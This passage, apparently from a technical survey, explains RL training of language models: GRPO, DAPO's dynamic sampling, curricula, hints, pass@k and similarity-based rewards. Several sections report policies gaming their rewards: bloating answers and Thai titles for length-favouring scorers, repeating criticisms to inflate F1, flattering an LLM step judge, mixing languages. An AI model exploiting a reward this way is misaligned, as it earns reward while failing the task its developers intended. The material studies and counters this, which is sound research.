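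*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) disagrees about the role of clipping and argues that, with random rewards, clipping mainly changes how varied the model's answers are. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) favors memorization and proposes that such training switches Qwen2.5 from reasoning to retrieving stored answers. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) reviews the dispute and considers it open because the experiments used different models, prompts and clipping. These explanations are compatible, since a model may know the answers, have a good method it doesn't always use, and be held back by an awkward prompt. Random updates could help with all three.

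The information in R1-Zero's reward probably made a difference. On AIME 2024, random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy by 10.2 points and correct rewards raised it by 15.3, while R1-Zero gained 62.3. DeepSeek removed from its pre-training data about six million texts that overlapped with mathematics tests, but it acknowledges that its filter can't catch paraphrases and that benchmarks from before 2024 may be contaminated. A better test is the 2024 Chinese high-school olympiad, which took place after the data's cutoff date. R1-Zero scored 88.1% there, compared with 43.2% for the ordinary DeepSeek-V3. Memorized answers can't explain that difference, but training may still have mainly strengthened methods the model already had. The conference version of *Spurious Rewards* recommends that future work separate the two effects by testing several model families and including a control run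 with meaningless rewards.

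## DAPO and the problems that every sampled answer gets wrong

R1-Zero's training sampled 16 answers to each question. If all 16 are wrong, or all 16 are right, every reward equals the group mean, so every advantage is 0 and GRPO learns nothing from the group. This is mainly a problem with exact-match rewards, because graded scores rarely tie exactly.

### How often a group is usable

If the policy solves a problem with probability p, all G answers in a group are right with probability p<sup>G</sup> and all are wrong with probability (1 − p)<sup>G</sup>. The chance of a usable group is what remains:

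$$P(\text{usable})=1-p^{G}-(1-p)^{G}$$

*Single-stream Policy Optimization*, a 2025 paper on training with one answer per problem, gives the average number of answers needed to get at least one right and one wrong as 1/(p(1 − p)) − 1, where p is the probability that an answer is right.

| Success rate p | Usable groups, G = 8 | Usable groups, G = 64 | Answers needed on average |
|---|---|---|---|
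| 0.5 | 99% | nearly 100% | 3 |
| 0.1 | 57% | 99.9% | 10 |
| 0.01 | 8% | 47% | 100 |
| 0.001 | 0.8% | 6% | 1,000 |

The figures are the same for problems that the policy nearly always solves, with 1 − p in place of p. When successes are rare, the chance of a usable group is roughly G times p. A group eight times as large is therefore at most about eight times as likely to be usable, and it takes eight times as much compute to generate.

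Real problem sets contain many problems that a model always fails or always solves. In *Thompson-Sampled Curriculum for GRPO*, Koyluoglu (2026) had the small model Qwen3-1.7B answer 37,970 mathematics problems eight times each. It failed every time on 34.3% of them and succeeded every time on 17.1%. When Koyluoglu trained it on randomly chosen problems, 62% of groups of four answers were unusable, and so were 31% of groups of 32.

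If the training objective includes a KL penalty, the penalty still acts on these groups. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) describes a run on 190 problems for which 512 sampled answers had all received the same score. The penalty dominated the updates, so training on these problems mainly kept the policy near its starting point.

### What a value network changes

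PPO compares each answer with its value network's forecast instead of a group average, so equal scores don't automatically cancel out. Suppose the network forecasts 0.3 for a problem and all eight answers fail. With λ at 1, each answer gets an advantage of about −0.3, so the update makes these eight wrong answers less likely, but countless others remain. The update also shrinks as the network trains on the same failures and lowers its forecast towards 0. Forecasts partway through an answer don't fix this either, because the network has never trained on a correct answer to this problem and can only generalize from other problems.

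GRPO can produce a similar effect. *NGRPO* (2025) adds an imaginary answer with the maximum reward to each group of wrong answers. With eight wrong answers and one imaginary correct one, the usual formula gives each wrong answer an advantage of −0.35. Again, the update does not show the policy what a correct answer looks like.

A good value network may still be worth training for other reasons. *VAPO* (Yue, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) made seven changes to PPO, many of them to improve the value network, and reported better results than GRPO and DAPO on AIME 2024 with the same starting model, Qwen2.5-32B. The comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from groups with equal scores.

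### DAPO

DAPO stands for "decoupled clip and dynamic sampling policy optimization". Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) developed it at ByteDance and Tsinghua University after failing to reproduce DeepSeek's results. DeepSeek had reported 47% on AIME 2024 from applying R1-Zero's method to Qwen2.5-32B, but the team's first GRPO run with that model reached only 30%.

DAPO uses dynamic sampling to deal with unusable groups. The program draws 16 answers to each problem, discards every group in which all answers are right or all are wrong, and continues with new problems until it has 512 usable groups. Without this step, each batch has fewer usable groups as the policy improves, because the policy gets more problems right in all 16 answers. The updates then become smaller and noisier.

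DAPO also raises PPO's upper clipping limit from 0.2 to 0.28. The usual limit restricts how much an update can raise the probability of an unlikely token, but it doesn't restrict very likely tokens. Yu and colleagues found that under this limit the policy soon settled on a few likely phrasings, and the answers in some groups became nearly identical. They left the lower limit at 0.2, because widening it would let training push some tokens' probabilities to zero.

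DAPO also averages the loss over all the tokens in a group, which avoids the division by each answer's length that Liu and colleagues criticized. The initial set-up penalized any answer that reached the length limit, even if the reasoning was sound. DAPO instead deducts nothing up to 16,384 tokens. The deduction then rises linearly to one point at 20,480 tokens, so an answer of 18,432 tokens loses half a point. DAPO has no KL penalty.

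The team rewrote problems to suit the exact-match check. For example, if the original answer was 11 − 2√6, the new version gave the form k − m√n for that answer and asked for k + m + n. The program then only had to check for the number 19. This avoids rejecting a correct expression because of its notation, though a wrong expression such as 10 − 3√6 gives the same sum.

Yu and colleagues added the changes one at a time:

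| Training | AIME 2024 accuracy |
|---|---|
| Ordinary GRPO | 30% |
| + ignoring answers cut off at the limit | 36% |
| + higher upper clipping limit | 38% |
| + gradual length penalty | 41% |
| + loss averaged over tokens | 42% |
| + dynamic sampling (full DAPO) | 50% |

Dynamic sampling brought the largest gain, 8 points. But the team tested the changes in only one order, so the table doesn't show what dynamic sampling would have added to ordinary GRPO. The team averaged 32 attempts at each problem, but AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so 8 points correspond to between two and three of them.

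### What discarding groups costs

DAPO beat DeepSeek's 47% in half as many training steps. However, those steps are updates, so the count leaves out the answers that dynamic sampling discards. *Single-stream Policy Optimization* warns that the number of sampling steps can be several times the reported number, for example five times. Yu and colleagues report that overall training time hardly changed, because the slowest answers largely determine how long a batch takes and their run needed fewer updates.

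Koyluoglu measured generation by the number of answers rather than by hours. With eight problems per step and eight answers to each, DAPO reached 42.5% on held-out problems, compared with 40.2% for ordinary random selection. Discarding groups improved the result, but because DAPO discarded half of them, it had to generate 137 answers per step instead of 64.

Dynamic sampling also doesn't help the policy learn to solve the problems behind the all-wrong groups. If the policy solves a problem once in a thousand attempts, dynamic sampling will discard more than 99% of that problem's groups of eight answers. Such problems are common. Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026) report in *POPE* that Qwen3-4B-Instruct failed all 32 attempts on more than half of DAPO's own training problems. *Train Less, Learn More* (2026) reports a correlation of −0.86 between the share of problems for which no sampled answer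 was correct and a model's relative performance during training. That doesn't prove that these problems hold training back, since a weaker model will fail more problems anyway.

### Choosing and ordering problems

A program can save much of this computation by predicting, before it generates any answers, which problems will produce mixed results. Koyluoglu sorted problems into nine bins by how many of eight attempts the untrained model got right. During training, the program kept an estimate of how much the scores in each bin varied. It drew problems mostly from the bins with the highest estimates and occasionally retried the others.

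With the settings used for the DAPO comparison, this curriculum reached 42.3%, almost the same as DAPO, using fewer than half as many answers. But it did so by avoiding the hardest problems. Almost none of the problems it chose were ones the untrained model had failed in all eight attempts. Koyluoglu notes that no method of choosing problems can create a gradient where the success rate is zero.

A curriculum can help with such problems if practice on easier ones raises that rate. Prakash and Buvanesh (2025), in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, tested this with a puzzle in which a model must find the path from the center of a star-shaped network to the end of one branch. Their model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, never solved networks with ten branches of ten points each, and ordinary training on them earned no reward. When half of the training puzzles had five branches of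 five points, the model learned to solve about 85% of the large ones.

Some easy puzzles did not help. When the easy networks had only two branches, the model learned to try two branches and then answer. When the branches were only two points long, it learned to look up the answer without searching. In both cases it solved the easy half of the training set and none of the hard half.

Qu and colleagues found that adding easy problems could slow learning on hard ones. They collected 256 mathematics problems that Qwen3-4B-Instruct had failed in all of 128 attempts. GRPO on these alone raised the success rate per attempt from 0.6% to 13.6%. The rate reached only 8.2% when 256 easier problems were added, and 2.2% with about a thousand. The researchers attribute this to interference, in which updates that improve performance on already solvable problems hold back progress on the others. In a test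 with two problems, an unrelated easy problem slowed learning on the hard one much more than a closely related one did. This is consistent with the network puzzle, where the useful easy version required the same search on a smaller scale.

GRPO learned from problems that the model had failed 128 times because the model's true success rate on them wasn't always zero. A model that solves a problem once in 200 attempts on average still has a 53% chance of failing 128 times in a row. Over a long training run, some of these problems produce a lucky success, which GRPO then reinforces strongly.

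### Starting from part of a solution

Hints make correct answers to hard problems more likely. In POPE (privileged on-policy exploration), the model receives the beginning of a human-written solution and continues from there. Qu and colleagues looked for the shortest opening from which the model succeeded at least once before training. If none worked, they used an opening of random length, less than a quarter of the solution. Half of the prompts for hard problems included a hint, and the other half gave only the problem.

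The table shows results without hints. The first two columns cover the hard training problems, and the last covers HMMT 2025, a mathematics competition that was not in the training set.

| Training | Hard problems, per attempt | Hard problems, at least once in 16 | HMMT 2025, per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.6% | 7.4% | 29.1% |
| Hard problems | 13.6% | 32.9% | 31.0% |
| Hard problems with hints | 15.5% | 42.5% | 37.8% |
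| Hard and 1,000 easy problems | 2.2% | 25.1% | 37.0% |
| The same with hints | 14.0% | 36.4% | 40.5% |
| Imitating full human solutions | 2.0% | 12.4% | 24.5% |

Hints made little difference to the success rate per attempt when the model trained only on hard problems, but they increased the number of problems it could solve at all. They also prevented most of the damage from adding easy problems. Imitating the same human solutions worked badly, probably because they are written so differently from the model's own reasoning.

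The researchers think the benefit carries over to problems without hints because the model often goes back over the hint while reasoning, and so practices steps close to the start of the problem. To test this, they told the model not to repeat or paraphrase any of the hint. It then did better on problems with hints but worse on problems without them.

POPE keeps the exact-match reward, so it adds no new way for a wrong answer to be rewarded. Its main limitation is that it needs a solution somebody has already written and a model that can continue it. Qu and colleagues acknowledge that hints may not be enough when a model lacks the necessary knowledge.

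### Credit for intermediate steps

Partial credit changes the reward so that good steps in a wrong answer earn points. A group of wrong answers can then have unequal scores, which gives the policy a training signal.

VinePPO scores a step by having the policy complete the solution several times from just before the step and several times from just after it. If 2 of 10 completions succeed from before the step and 5 of 10 from after it, the step scores 0.3. When Prakash and Buvanesh tried VinePPO on the large networks, every completion failed, so every step scored zero.

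They then completed the solutions with models that could already solve 65% or 85% of the large networks. This gave 50% to 60% of the steps a nonzero score, but the policy still solved no test puzzles, and its answers often degenerated into repeated characters or words. The researchers suspect that these models were too different from the policy for their successes to show which steps would help it.

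A language model can instead grade each step of the working. This produces unequal scores for almost any group, but the reward now depends on a judge whose mistakes the policy can exploit. Suppose the reward is half the average step score plus half a point for a correct final answer, and four wrong answers have average step scores of 0.9, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.1. Their rewards are 0.45, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.05, and their advantages are +1.4, 0, 0 and −1.4, so training makes the wrong answer that the judge scored highest more likely. Giving the step scores less weight wouldn't change these advantages, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. A policy trained this way can learn to write fluent working that earns more reward while it solves fewer problems.

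A simple safeguard is to count the step score s only if the final answer is correct:

$$R=\tfrac12\,c+\tfrac12\,c\,s$$

where c is 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. A persuasive wrong answer now earns nothing, and every correct answer earns at least half a point. The step scores only rank correct answers against one another, so the policy can still flatter the judge, but not by giving a wrong answer. The rule even makes groups usable when every answer is correct, as long as the step scores differ.

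When every answer is wrong, though, every reward is 0 again. The safeguard stops the gaming on these problems by removing the partial credit that was supposed to help with them. With the safeguard in place, the reward can improve how a policy solves problems it already sometimes gets right, but it can't help the policy solve the others for the first time.

### New abilities or more frequent ones

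GRPO can only reinforce correct answers that the policy has already sampled, so it is unclear whether exact-match training teaches a model anything new. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) investigated this in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* using pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy, while pass@k with k in the hundreds shows roughly which problems a model can solve at all.

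Training can raise pass@1 while lowering pass@256. Suppose a base model solves one problem 20% of the time and another 2% of the time, and training changes these rates to 90% and 0%. Average pass@1 rises from 11% to 45%, but average pass@256 falls from nearly 100% to 50%.

Yue, Chen and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. Trained models did better with few attempts, but their base models overtook them after tens or hundreds. On one mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 points ahead at k = 128. In another run, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 declined. Lucky guesses don't seem to explain the base models' results, because the researchers found at least one valid line of reasoning for 24 of the 25 GSM8K problems that one base model rarely solved.

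The choice of algorithm made little difference. The team compared six, including PPO, GRPO and DAPO, by subtracting each trained model's pass@1 from the base model's pass@256, and the gap was between 42.6 and 43.9 points for all of them. By contrast, a model trained to imitate R1's answers had a much higher pass@k than its base model at every k, which suggests that it had learned something new from R1.

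Later results partly support this. Compared with random selection, Koyluoglu's curriculum increased the share of problems that the model solved in all 16 attempts, but not the share it solved at least once. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) concludes that such training changes a model's output probabilities but not its internal representation of arithmetic errors.

In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) argue that the limit lies in the usual training method. In each of three rounds, they used 256 attempts per problem to find problems at or just beyond the edge of a model's ability. They trained the model on a teacher's solutions to about 20 of these problems, then ran ordinary GRPO on problems of suitable difficulty. Across five models, pass@256 rose by an average of 9.8 points over the base models,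 while ordinary training lowered it by 0.5. The new method solved 226 of the 538 cases in which a base model had failed all 256 attempts. The total number of unsolved cases fell only to 350, so the new method must also have failed on 38 cases that the base models could solve.

This result is weak evidence against Yue, Chen and colleagues because it relies on a teacher's solutions, and they had already found that a teacher can extend what a model can solve. The average for ordinary training also combines very different results. Ordinary training raised Qwen3-8B's pass@256 on AIME 2025 from 12.2% to 36.7%, but lowered a Llama model's pass@256 on AIME 2024 from 53.3% to 36.7%.

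The network puzzle is better evidence that reinforcement learning can produce a new ability, because the model went from no observed successes to about 85% without a teacher. But it could already solve small networks, so it may have learned to apply the same search more reliably and for longer. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that combining skills in this way counts as a new ability. A survey, *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), concludes that the outcome depends on the base model. Training mostly sharpens what the model already does well, but it may produce new behavior on problems just beyond its reach.

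Part of the disagreement comes from using pass@256, which can't reliably distinguish a rare ability from a missing one. A problem that a model solves once in a thousand attempts has a 77% chance of remaining unsolved after 256. The distinction also matters less in practice than it may seem, because raising a success rate from one in a thousand to one in two gives users a correct answer they would otherwise almost never see. It also raises the share of usable groups of eight answers from under 1% to 99%.

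## Similarity rewards under GRPO: long answers and Thai news titles

Similarity rewards usually give GRPO a training signal, whereas exact match gives none when every sampled answer fails. They also suit long answers, which can be good without matching a reference word for word. Training on ROUGE made summaries hard to read in 2017, but newer scorers compare meaning instead of counting words. Whether they work as rewards depends on how the policy can raise the score and how reliably the score distinguishes between sampled answers.

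### Scoring closeness in meaning

An embedding model is a neural network that turns a text into a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. Developers train it on pairs of texts with the same meaning, such as a sentence and its translation, so that the vectors of a pair end up close together and those of unrelated texts far apart. The usual measure of closeness is the cosine of the angle between two vectors:

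$$\cos(a,b)=\frac{a\cdot b}{\|a\|\,\|b\|}$$

Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. For example, the vectors (3, 4) and (4, 3) have a cosine similarity of 24/25, or 0.96.

For each token in the output, BERTScore finds the reference token with the most similar embedding, then averages these similarities to get precision. The same search from the reference to the output gives recall, and the final score is usually their F1. BERTScore penalizes a paraphrase much less than ROUGE does, but it may also penalize an error less. The digits "8" and "9" occur in similar contexts, so "9 May 1945" would probably score close to the correct "8 May 1945".

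A reranker reads both texts together. Search engines use rerankers to put the most relevant results first, and many recent ones are language models that answer whether a candidate text matches a query. If z₊ and z₋ are the model's raw scores for "yes" and "no", the reward is

$$r=\frac{e^{z_+}}{e^{z_+}+e^{z_-}}$$

This is the Bradley–Terry formula with "yes" and "no" in place of two answers. Because the model reads the texts together, it can check details that a single vector may lose. The query can also be the text that the policy had to translate or summarize, and then the reward needs no reference answer.

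### Four rewards for long answers

Li and colleagues compared four rewards on both the 1.5- and 3-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5-Instruct. The training prompts came from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations, a set of instructions answered by an OpenAI model, and a set of instructions that a language model wrote to match existing web documents. GRPO sampled four answers to each prompt.

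Two of the rewards were ROUGE-L and BERTScore. The third was a 3-billion-parameter reward model, trained on about 80,000 comparisons, that does not use the reference. The fourth was PrefBERT, the researchers' own 150-million-parameter scorer. It takes the reference and the answer as input, but not the question, and outputs a number between 0 and 1. The researchers trained it on about 19,000 answers already rated for quality from 1 to 5, rescaling each rating s to (s − 1)/4 and minimizing the squared error. Like a similarity score, PrefBERT compares texts, but it learned from the ratings which differences matter.

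GPT-4 rated the trained models' answers from 1 to 5. For the 3-billion-parameter models, people also rated answers to 150 of the test prompts.

| Training | GPT-4, 1.5B | GPT-4, 3B | People, 3B | Words per answer, 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.21 | 3.59 | 3.21 | 194 |
| Imitating the references | 2.57 | 2.59 | 1.93 | 146 |
| BERTScore reward | 2.47 | 3.49 | 3.23 | 180 |
| ROUGE-L reward | 2.62 | 3.37 | 3.31 | 182 |
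| PrefBERT reward | 3.74 | 3.98 | 3.36 | 258 |
| Reward model | 3.79 | 3.99 | 2.55 | 710 |

GPT-4 rated the policy trained with the reward model as highly as the one trained with PrefBERT, but people rated it below the untrained policy. During training, the reward rose closely with answer length, and by step 60 the policy was writing answers up to the 1,024-token limit. Li and colleagues think GPT-4's ratings didn't reflect the drop in quality because GPT-4 also favors long answers.

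The human ratings have weaknesses too. The four raters also wrote the paper, and although they didn't see the models' names, they may have recognized some models by their style. Answers from the PrefBERT policy used structured formatting 81% of the time, compared with 29% for the untrained model. PrefBERT's overall rating of 3.36 is also lower than its rating on each of the three data sets (3.50 to 3.60). An average can't be lower than every value in it, so at least one of these figures is wrong. The share of answers rated 4 or 5 separates the policies better, at 51% for PrefBERT and about 42% for both BERTScore and ROUGE-L. The evidence that PrefBERT beats the reward model is strong, but its lead over the older metrics at this size is less certain.

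The ROUGE-L and BERTScore rewards made the smaller model much worse. Over the whole run, the ROUGE-L reward rose by only 0.05 and the BERTScore reward by 0.25. Li and colleagues suggest that the signal was too weak and led to vague, generic answers. Another possible explanation is the quality of the reference answers. Many were casual Reddit replies, some of them wrong, and the model trained to imitate them scored 2.57, far below its starting point. Rewarding similarity to those answers would also make the policy worse, even if the signal were strong.

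### Titles five times too long

The main reward in the next case used no references, so poor references can't explain it. Su, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Source-Grounded Semantic Reinforcement Learning for Low-Resource Target-Language Generation*, taught a 3-billion-parameter model with weak Thai to write Thai titles for Chinese news. Supervised training used 10,000 Chinese titles with Thai translations. For 100,000 Chinese examples without translations, a reranker scored how well each Thai output matched the Chinese source. A language check set the reward to zero unless the output was mostly Thai, with no Chinese characters and little Latin script.

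The reference titles average 162 characters. With only the reranker and the language check, the policy's outputs reached 867 characters. The researchers tried two ways of controlling length and also replaced GRPO with Dr. GRPO. A language model then scored the outputs on five criteria, including whether they kept the people, places and numbers from the source.

| Reward and algorithm | Characters | Average score | Names and numbers | Conciseness |
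|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reranker and language check | 867 | 1.70 | 1.78 | 1.22 |
| With length control relative to the batch | 532 | 2.30 | 2.33 | 1.74 |
| With an absolute limit based on the source | 180 | 1.44 | 1.40 | 1.60 |
| Batch-relative control, Dr. GRPO | 709 | 1.28 | 1.44 | 0.98 |

The batch-relative control, which came with a small penalty for repeated phrases, starts deducting points when an output is 2.5 times as long as the median of its batch. The deduction grows to 0.20 points at five times the median. This penalizes unusually long outputs but doesn't prevent all outputs from getting longer together. If every title in the batch grows to 500 characters, the median is also 500, and no title loses points for length.

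The absolute length limit brought the titles close to the references in length, but the titles lost names, events and facts. They scored lower for conciseness than titles three times as long, perhaps because that criterion also covers title style. Su and colleagues think the limit left the policy too little room to explore ways of expressing the source in Thai.

Dr. GRPO was worth trying because GRPO divides by answer length, which can favor long wrong answers. Dr. GRPO removes that division, but the titles were longer and worse, so Su and colleagues attribute the problem to the reward. Their explanation is plausible because the reranker judges relevance, and a longer text can cover more of the source. Still, one run with one alternative can't rule out every effect of the algorithm.

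They let the policy write long titles during reinforcement learning, then trained it for one more pass on the 10,000 translated titles, which restored the format. A language model preferred the final model to the one from before reinforcement learning in 72.3% of cases. The extra pass of supervised training may account for some of that gain. But on 100 long translations, a task it hadn't trained on, the final model scored 3.40 compared with 2.70, so it probably learned something useful even while exploiting the reward.

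### Rewards for coverage

A relevance score behaves much like recall, because neither penalizes extra text. The same weakness appeared in a different task when Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, trained models to compare two answers, criticize them and name the better one. A model that guesses has a 50% chance of being right, so the researchers also rewarded critiques that made the same points as a human critic's. Another language model listed the points in both critiques and matched them.

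They first tested several versions of this score on 49 critiques they had labeled as sound or unsound. Recall over all the points was the most accurate, at 93.9% with the strongest matching model. When they used recall as a reward, the policy wrote more and more criticisms, and the reward rose while performance on benchmarks fell.

Suppose the human critic made two points. A critique that lists ten points, including both of these, has a recall of 1, while a focused critique with one right point and one wrong one has a recall of 0.5. F1 also takes precision into account, which is 0.2 for the long list and 0.5 for the focused critique, so the long list scores 0.33 and the focused critique scores 0.5. Wang and colleagues switched to F1 and gave the extra reward only when the F1 score was above 0.5 and the policy had also named the right answer.

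With longer training, the policy also learned to exploit F1 by repeating the same criticism. If the matching model counts every repetition as a match, a critique that makes its right point nine times and its wrong point once has a precision of 0.9. Its recall is still 0.5, but its F1 rises to 0.64, which is enough for the extra reward. The researchers then instructed the matching model to check for repetition first. As with learned reward models, accuracy on a fixed set of examples had done little to predict how the policy would exploit the reward.

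### Scores too close together

Su and colleagues also tried rewarding the Thai titles by their cosine similarity to the reference, using a general-purpose embedding model. The policy exploited this reward much less. Extra material changes the direction of the output's embedding, so it can lower the cosine even when the output still contains everything in the reference. For example, if the reference embedding points along (1, 0), adding unrelated content might move the output's embedding from (1, 0) to (1, 0.5), which lowers the similarity from 1 to 0.89.

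But this reward failed in another way, because it gave good and bad titles similar scores, between 55 and 70 out of 100. The final model was worse than the one trained with the reranker. Making a reward harder to fake doesn't ensure that it separates answers clearly, and a reward that does separate them clearly may still rely on a feature the policy can fake.

Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, explain why bunched scores can slow learning even when the scorer ranks every pair of answers correctly. The usual test of a reward model looks only at the ranking. A policy gradient also depends on the gaps between scores, which the researchers summarize as the variance of the reward over the policy's own answers to a prompt. They prove that the time needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to

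$$\mathrm{Var}(r)^{-1/3}$$

Cutting the variance to a thousandth raises this minimum time tenfold. In a simplified setting, training can provably be arbitrarily slow with a perfectly accurate reward model, and fast with one that ranks almost every pair wrongly but gives a good answer a much higher score. The variance also depends on the policy, so the best reward model for one policy may be a poor choice for another.

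Razin and colleagues tested this on a 2.8-billion-parameter model, with a strong reward model as the gold standard. They trained five proxies on different mixtures of comparisons and made a sixth by squeezing the gold scores together without changing their order. The sixth was perfectly accurate but had the lowest variance, and the policy trained on it improved more slowly than policies trained on less accurate proxies. Over the first pass through the data, the gain in gold score had a correlation of 0.83 with variance and −0.51 with accuracy on existing comparisons. An average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, at 0.94. These correlations come from only a few rewards, one of them squeezed on purpose. A proxy also worked better than the gold reward at first, but this lead didn't last. With longer training, the gold score stopped rising sooner with the proxies and could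 fall, which Razin and colleagues attribute to reward hacking.

### What GRPO's normalization changes

The main experiments by Razin and colleagues used RLOO, a method that subtracts the average score of the other sampled answers but does not divide by the standard deviation. GRPO does divide, and this matters for their argument. For one prompt, the plain policy gradient can't be larger than

$$\sigma_r\,\sqrt{\mathbb{E}\,\|\nabla\log\pi\|^2}$$

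where σ<sub>r</sub> is the standard deviation of the reward. As the scores bunch together, σ<sub>r</sub> shrinks and the gradient has to shrink with it. Dividing by σ<sub>r</sub> removes this limit. If a scorer is accurate and has only squeezed its scores in proportion, GRPO therefore undoes the squeezing completely.

Yet Razin and colleagues report that the implications of their theory hold for GRPO in practice. One possible reason is that normalization magnifies errors along with real differences. Suppose real differences in quality move a score by a standard deviation of 0.01, and accidents of wording move it by 0.03. The share of the variance in the advantages that reflects quality is then

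$$\frac{0.01^2}{0.01^2+0.03^2}=10\%$$

If quality moved the score by 0.09 instead, the share would be 90%. GRPO makes equally large updates in both cases, so a scorer that barely separates answers may make learning noisy rather than slow. RLOO would at least give a prompt with close scores little weight compared with prompts whose scores are far apart. So for the Thai titles, the narrow range of the embedding scores should have mattered less than whether the small differences within it were right.

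The range of similarity scores matters when the reward has other parts. If similarity varies by 0.15 within a group and a length penalty can reach 0.20, the penalty can outweigh any difference in similarity. GRPO normalizes only the total reward, so it can't correct the balance between the parts.

### Stretching the scores

Pappone, Lazzaroni and colleagues (2025), in *Shaping Explanations*, dealt with bunched scores directly. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model to explain answers to Italian medical-school entrance questions, with tutors' explanations as references. Raw cosines between explanations were nearly all high, so they subtracted a second similarity:

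$$R_{\text{sim}}=4\,\big[\cos(g,t)-\cos(g,m)\big]$$

Here g is the embedding of the policy's explanation, t that of the tutor's, and m the average embedding of a random set of explanations. An explanation with a similarity of 0.90 to the tutor's and 0.75 to the average gets 0.60. A more generic one, with similarities of 0.80 and 0.78, gets 0.08. The factor of 4 sets how much the explanation counts relative to the other rewards, which were one point each for the correct answer, the required format and some written reasoning. Without those rewards, GRPO's normalization would cancel the factor. The subtraction would still matter, because it lowers the score of text that resembles every explanation in the data.

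Language-model judges preferred explanations produced with the embedding reward to those produced with a ROUGE-L reward. The gap was 47 Elo points, which corresponds to winning about 57% of comparisons. Adding ROUGE-L to the embedding reward made the result slightly worse. The choice of reward barely affected accuracy on the questions, which was about 58% with the embedding, ROUGE-L and language-model-judge rewards.

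In an earlier paper on Tibetan, *Reinforcement Learning with Semantic Rewards Enables Low-Resource Language Expansion without Alignment Tax* (2026), Su and several of the same colleagues used a threshold. With s as the cosine similarity to the reference, the reward is

$$R_{\text{sim}}=\max\left(0,\;\frac{s-\tau}{1-\tau}\right)$$

where τ is roughly the similarity that the model reached after brief supervised training. If τ is 0.5, a similarity of 0.8 earns 0.6, and anything below 0.5 earns nothing. The threshold stops the policy from learning from differences among bad outputs, where the embedding model is least reliable.

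The embedding model handles both Tibetan and Chinese, so a mixture of the two can score well. Without a check, the policy often produced such mixtures. The researchers added one point for output in a single language and gave the similarity reward a weight of 1.5. They call the check a hard constraint, but a mixed output can still outscore a single-language one. A mixed output with a similarity reward of 0.9 gets 1.35 in total, while a purely Tibetan one with 0.2 gets 1.3. Multiplying the reward by zero, as they later did for the Thai titles, prevents this.

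A language-model judge preferred the headlines from this training to those from supervised training on all the data, by 51% to 35%. For translation, it preferred supervised training, by 59% to 34%. Imitation works better for translation because a translation has to stay close to one meaning, while many different headlines can be good. Reinforcement learning did less damage to the model's Chinese. After the translation training, the reinforcement-learning model scored 47.0 on a Chinese reading test, compared with 41.8 for the supervised model.

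The embedding model in this study was trained on Chinese and Tibetan sentence pairs, while the one that gave the Thai titles closely bunched scores was general-purpose. In the study of Thai titles, Su and colleagues also tried a Tibetan scorer trained on the same kind of image captions that the policy had to translate. It worked equally well whether it compared the output with the Tibetan reference or the Chinese source. This suggests that the embedding model's training data matters a good deal, though they had no Tibetan reranker for comparison.

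### An embedding reward where exact match stays at zero

The case for graded scores is clearest when a weak model almost never gets an exact match. *Parent-Guided Semantic Reward Model (PGSRM)* (Plashchinsky, 2025) compares two rewards for training versions of GPT-2, a model from 2019, using a form of PPO without clipping. The five tasks included naming the color that two others make, giving a word's opposite and copying a sentence. GPT-4o mini wrote the references. One reward was 1 for a correct output and 0 otherwise. The other was the cosine similarity to the reference, with negative values set to zero, raised to the fourth power. The fourth power spreads out the high scores, so that 0.80, 0.90 and 0.95 become 0.41, 0.66 and 0.81. Unlike multiplying by a constant, it changes the relative spacing of the scores, so it would also affect training under GRPO.

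In runs of 100,000 sampled outputs, the binary reward stayed near zero on all five tasks, while the embedding reward rose on all of them. On the opposites task, the embedding reward rose from a low level to between 0.7 and 0.8. But each run was judged by its own training reward, so the experiment doesn't show how many outputs became correct. On the copying task, rewards of 0.6 to 0.8 correspond to cosines of about 0.88 to 0.95, which a close paraphrase could reach. The opposites result is especially doubtful because "hot" and "cold" appear in similar contexts and tend to have similar embeddings. When the task was to rewrite happy sentences as sad ones, the reward jumped to 0.4 and stayed there while the policy's outputs lost nearly all their variety. Plashchinsky warns that generic responses can exploit such rewards. The experiment does show that PPO can learn from a graded score when exact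 match provides no signal.

### BLEU works after all

*BLEUBERI* (Chang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) first tested how often BLEU, one of the oldest metrics, agrees with people about which of two chatbot answers is better. With five references written by language models, BLEU picked the answer users preferred 74.2% of the time, compared with 76.7% for an 8-billion-parameter reward model and 65.1% for always picking the longer answer.

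The result depended heavily on the references. Training with a single reference from a strong model reached about 72% at best, but a reference from a model with half a billion parameters gave only 60.9%. References from Gemini 2.5 Pro gave only 69.5%, apparently because they were 4.5 times as long as the answers. At that ratio, length affects the BLEU score far more than wording does. The brevity penalty multiplies the score by 0.03, and making an answer 10% longer raises the score by half if its precision stays the same.

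The training prompts were the 5,000 on which the starting model had the lowest BLEU scores, out of a pool of 50,000 mostly about writing. The table shows average scores on four instruction-following tests, judged by a language model.

| Training | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.3 | 30.1 | 29.1 |
| GRPO, random rewards | 35.3 | 25.8 | not tested |
| Imitating the references | 40.0 | 32.2 | 33.2 |
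| GRPO, BLEU | 44.6 | 33.8 | 32.2 |
| GRPO, reward model | 45.9 | 36.2 | 31.6 |
| The developers' own version | 51.2 | 39.6 | 40.1 |

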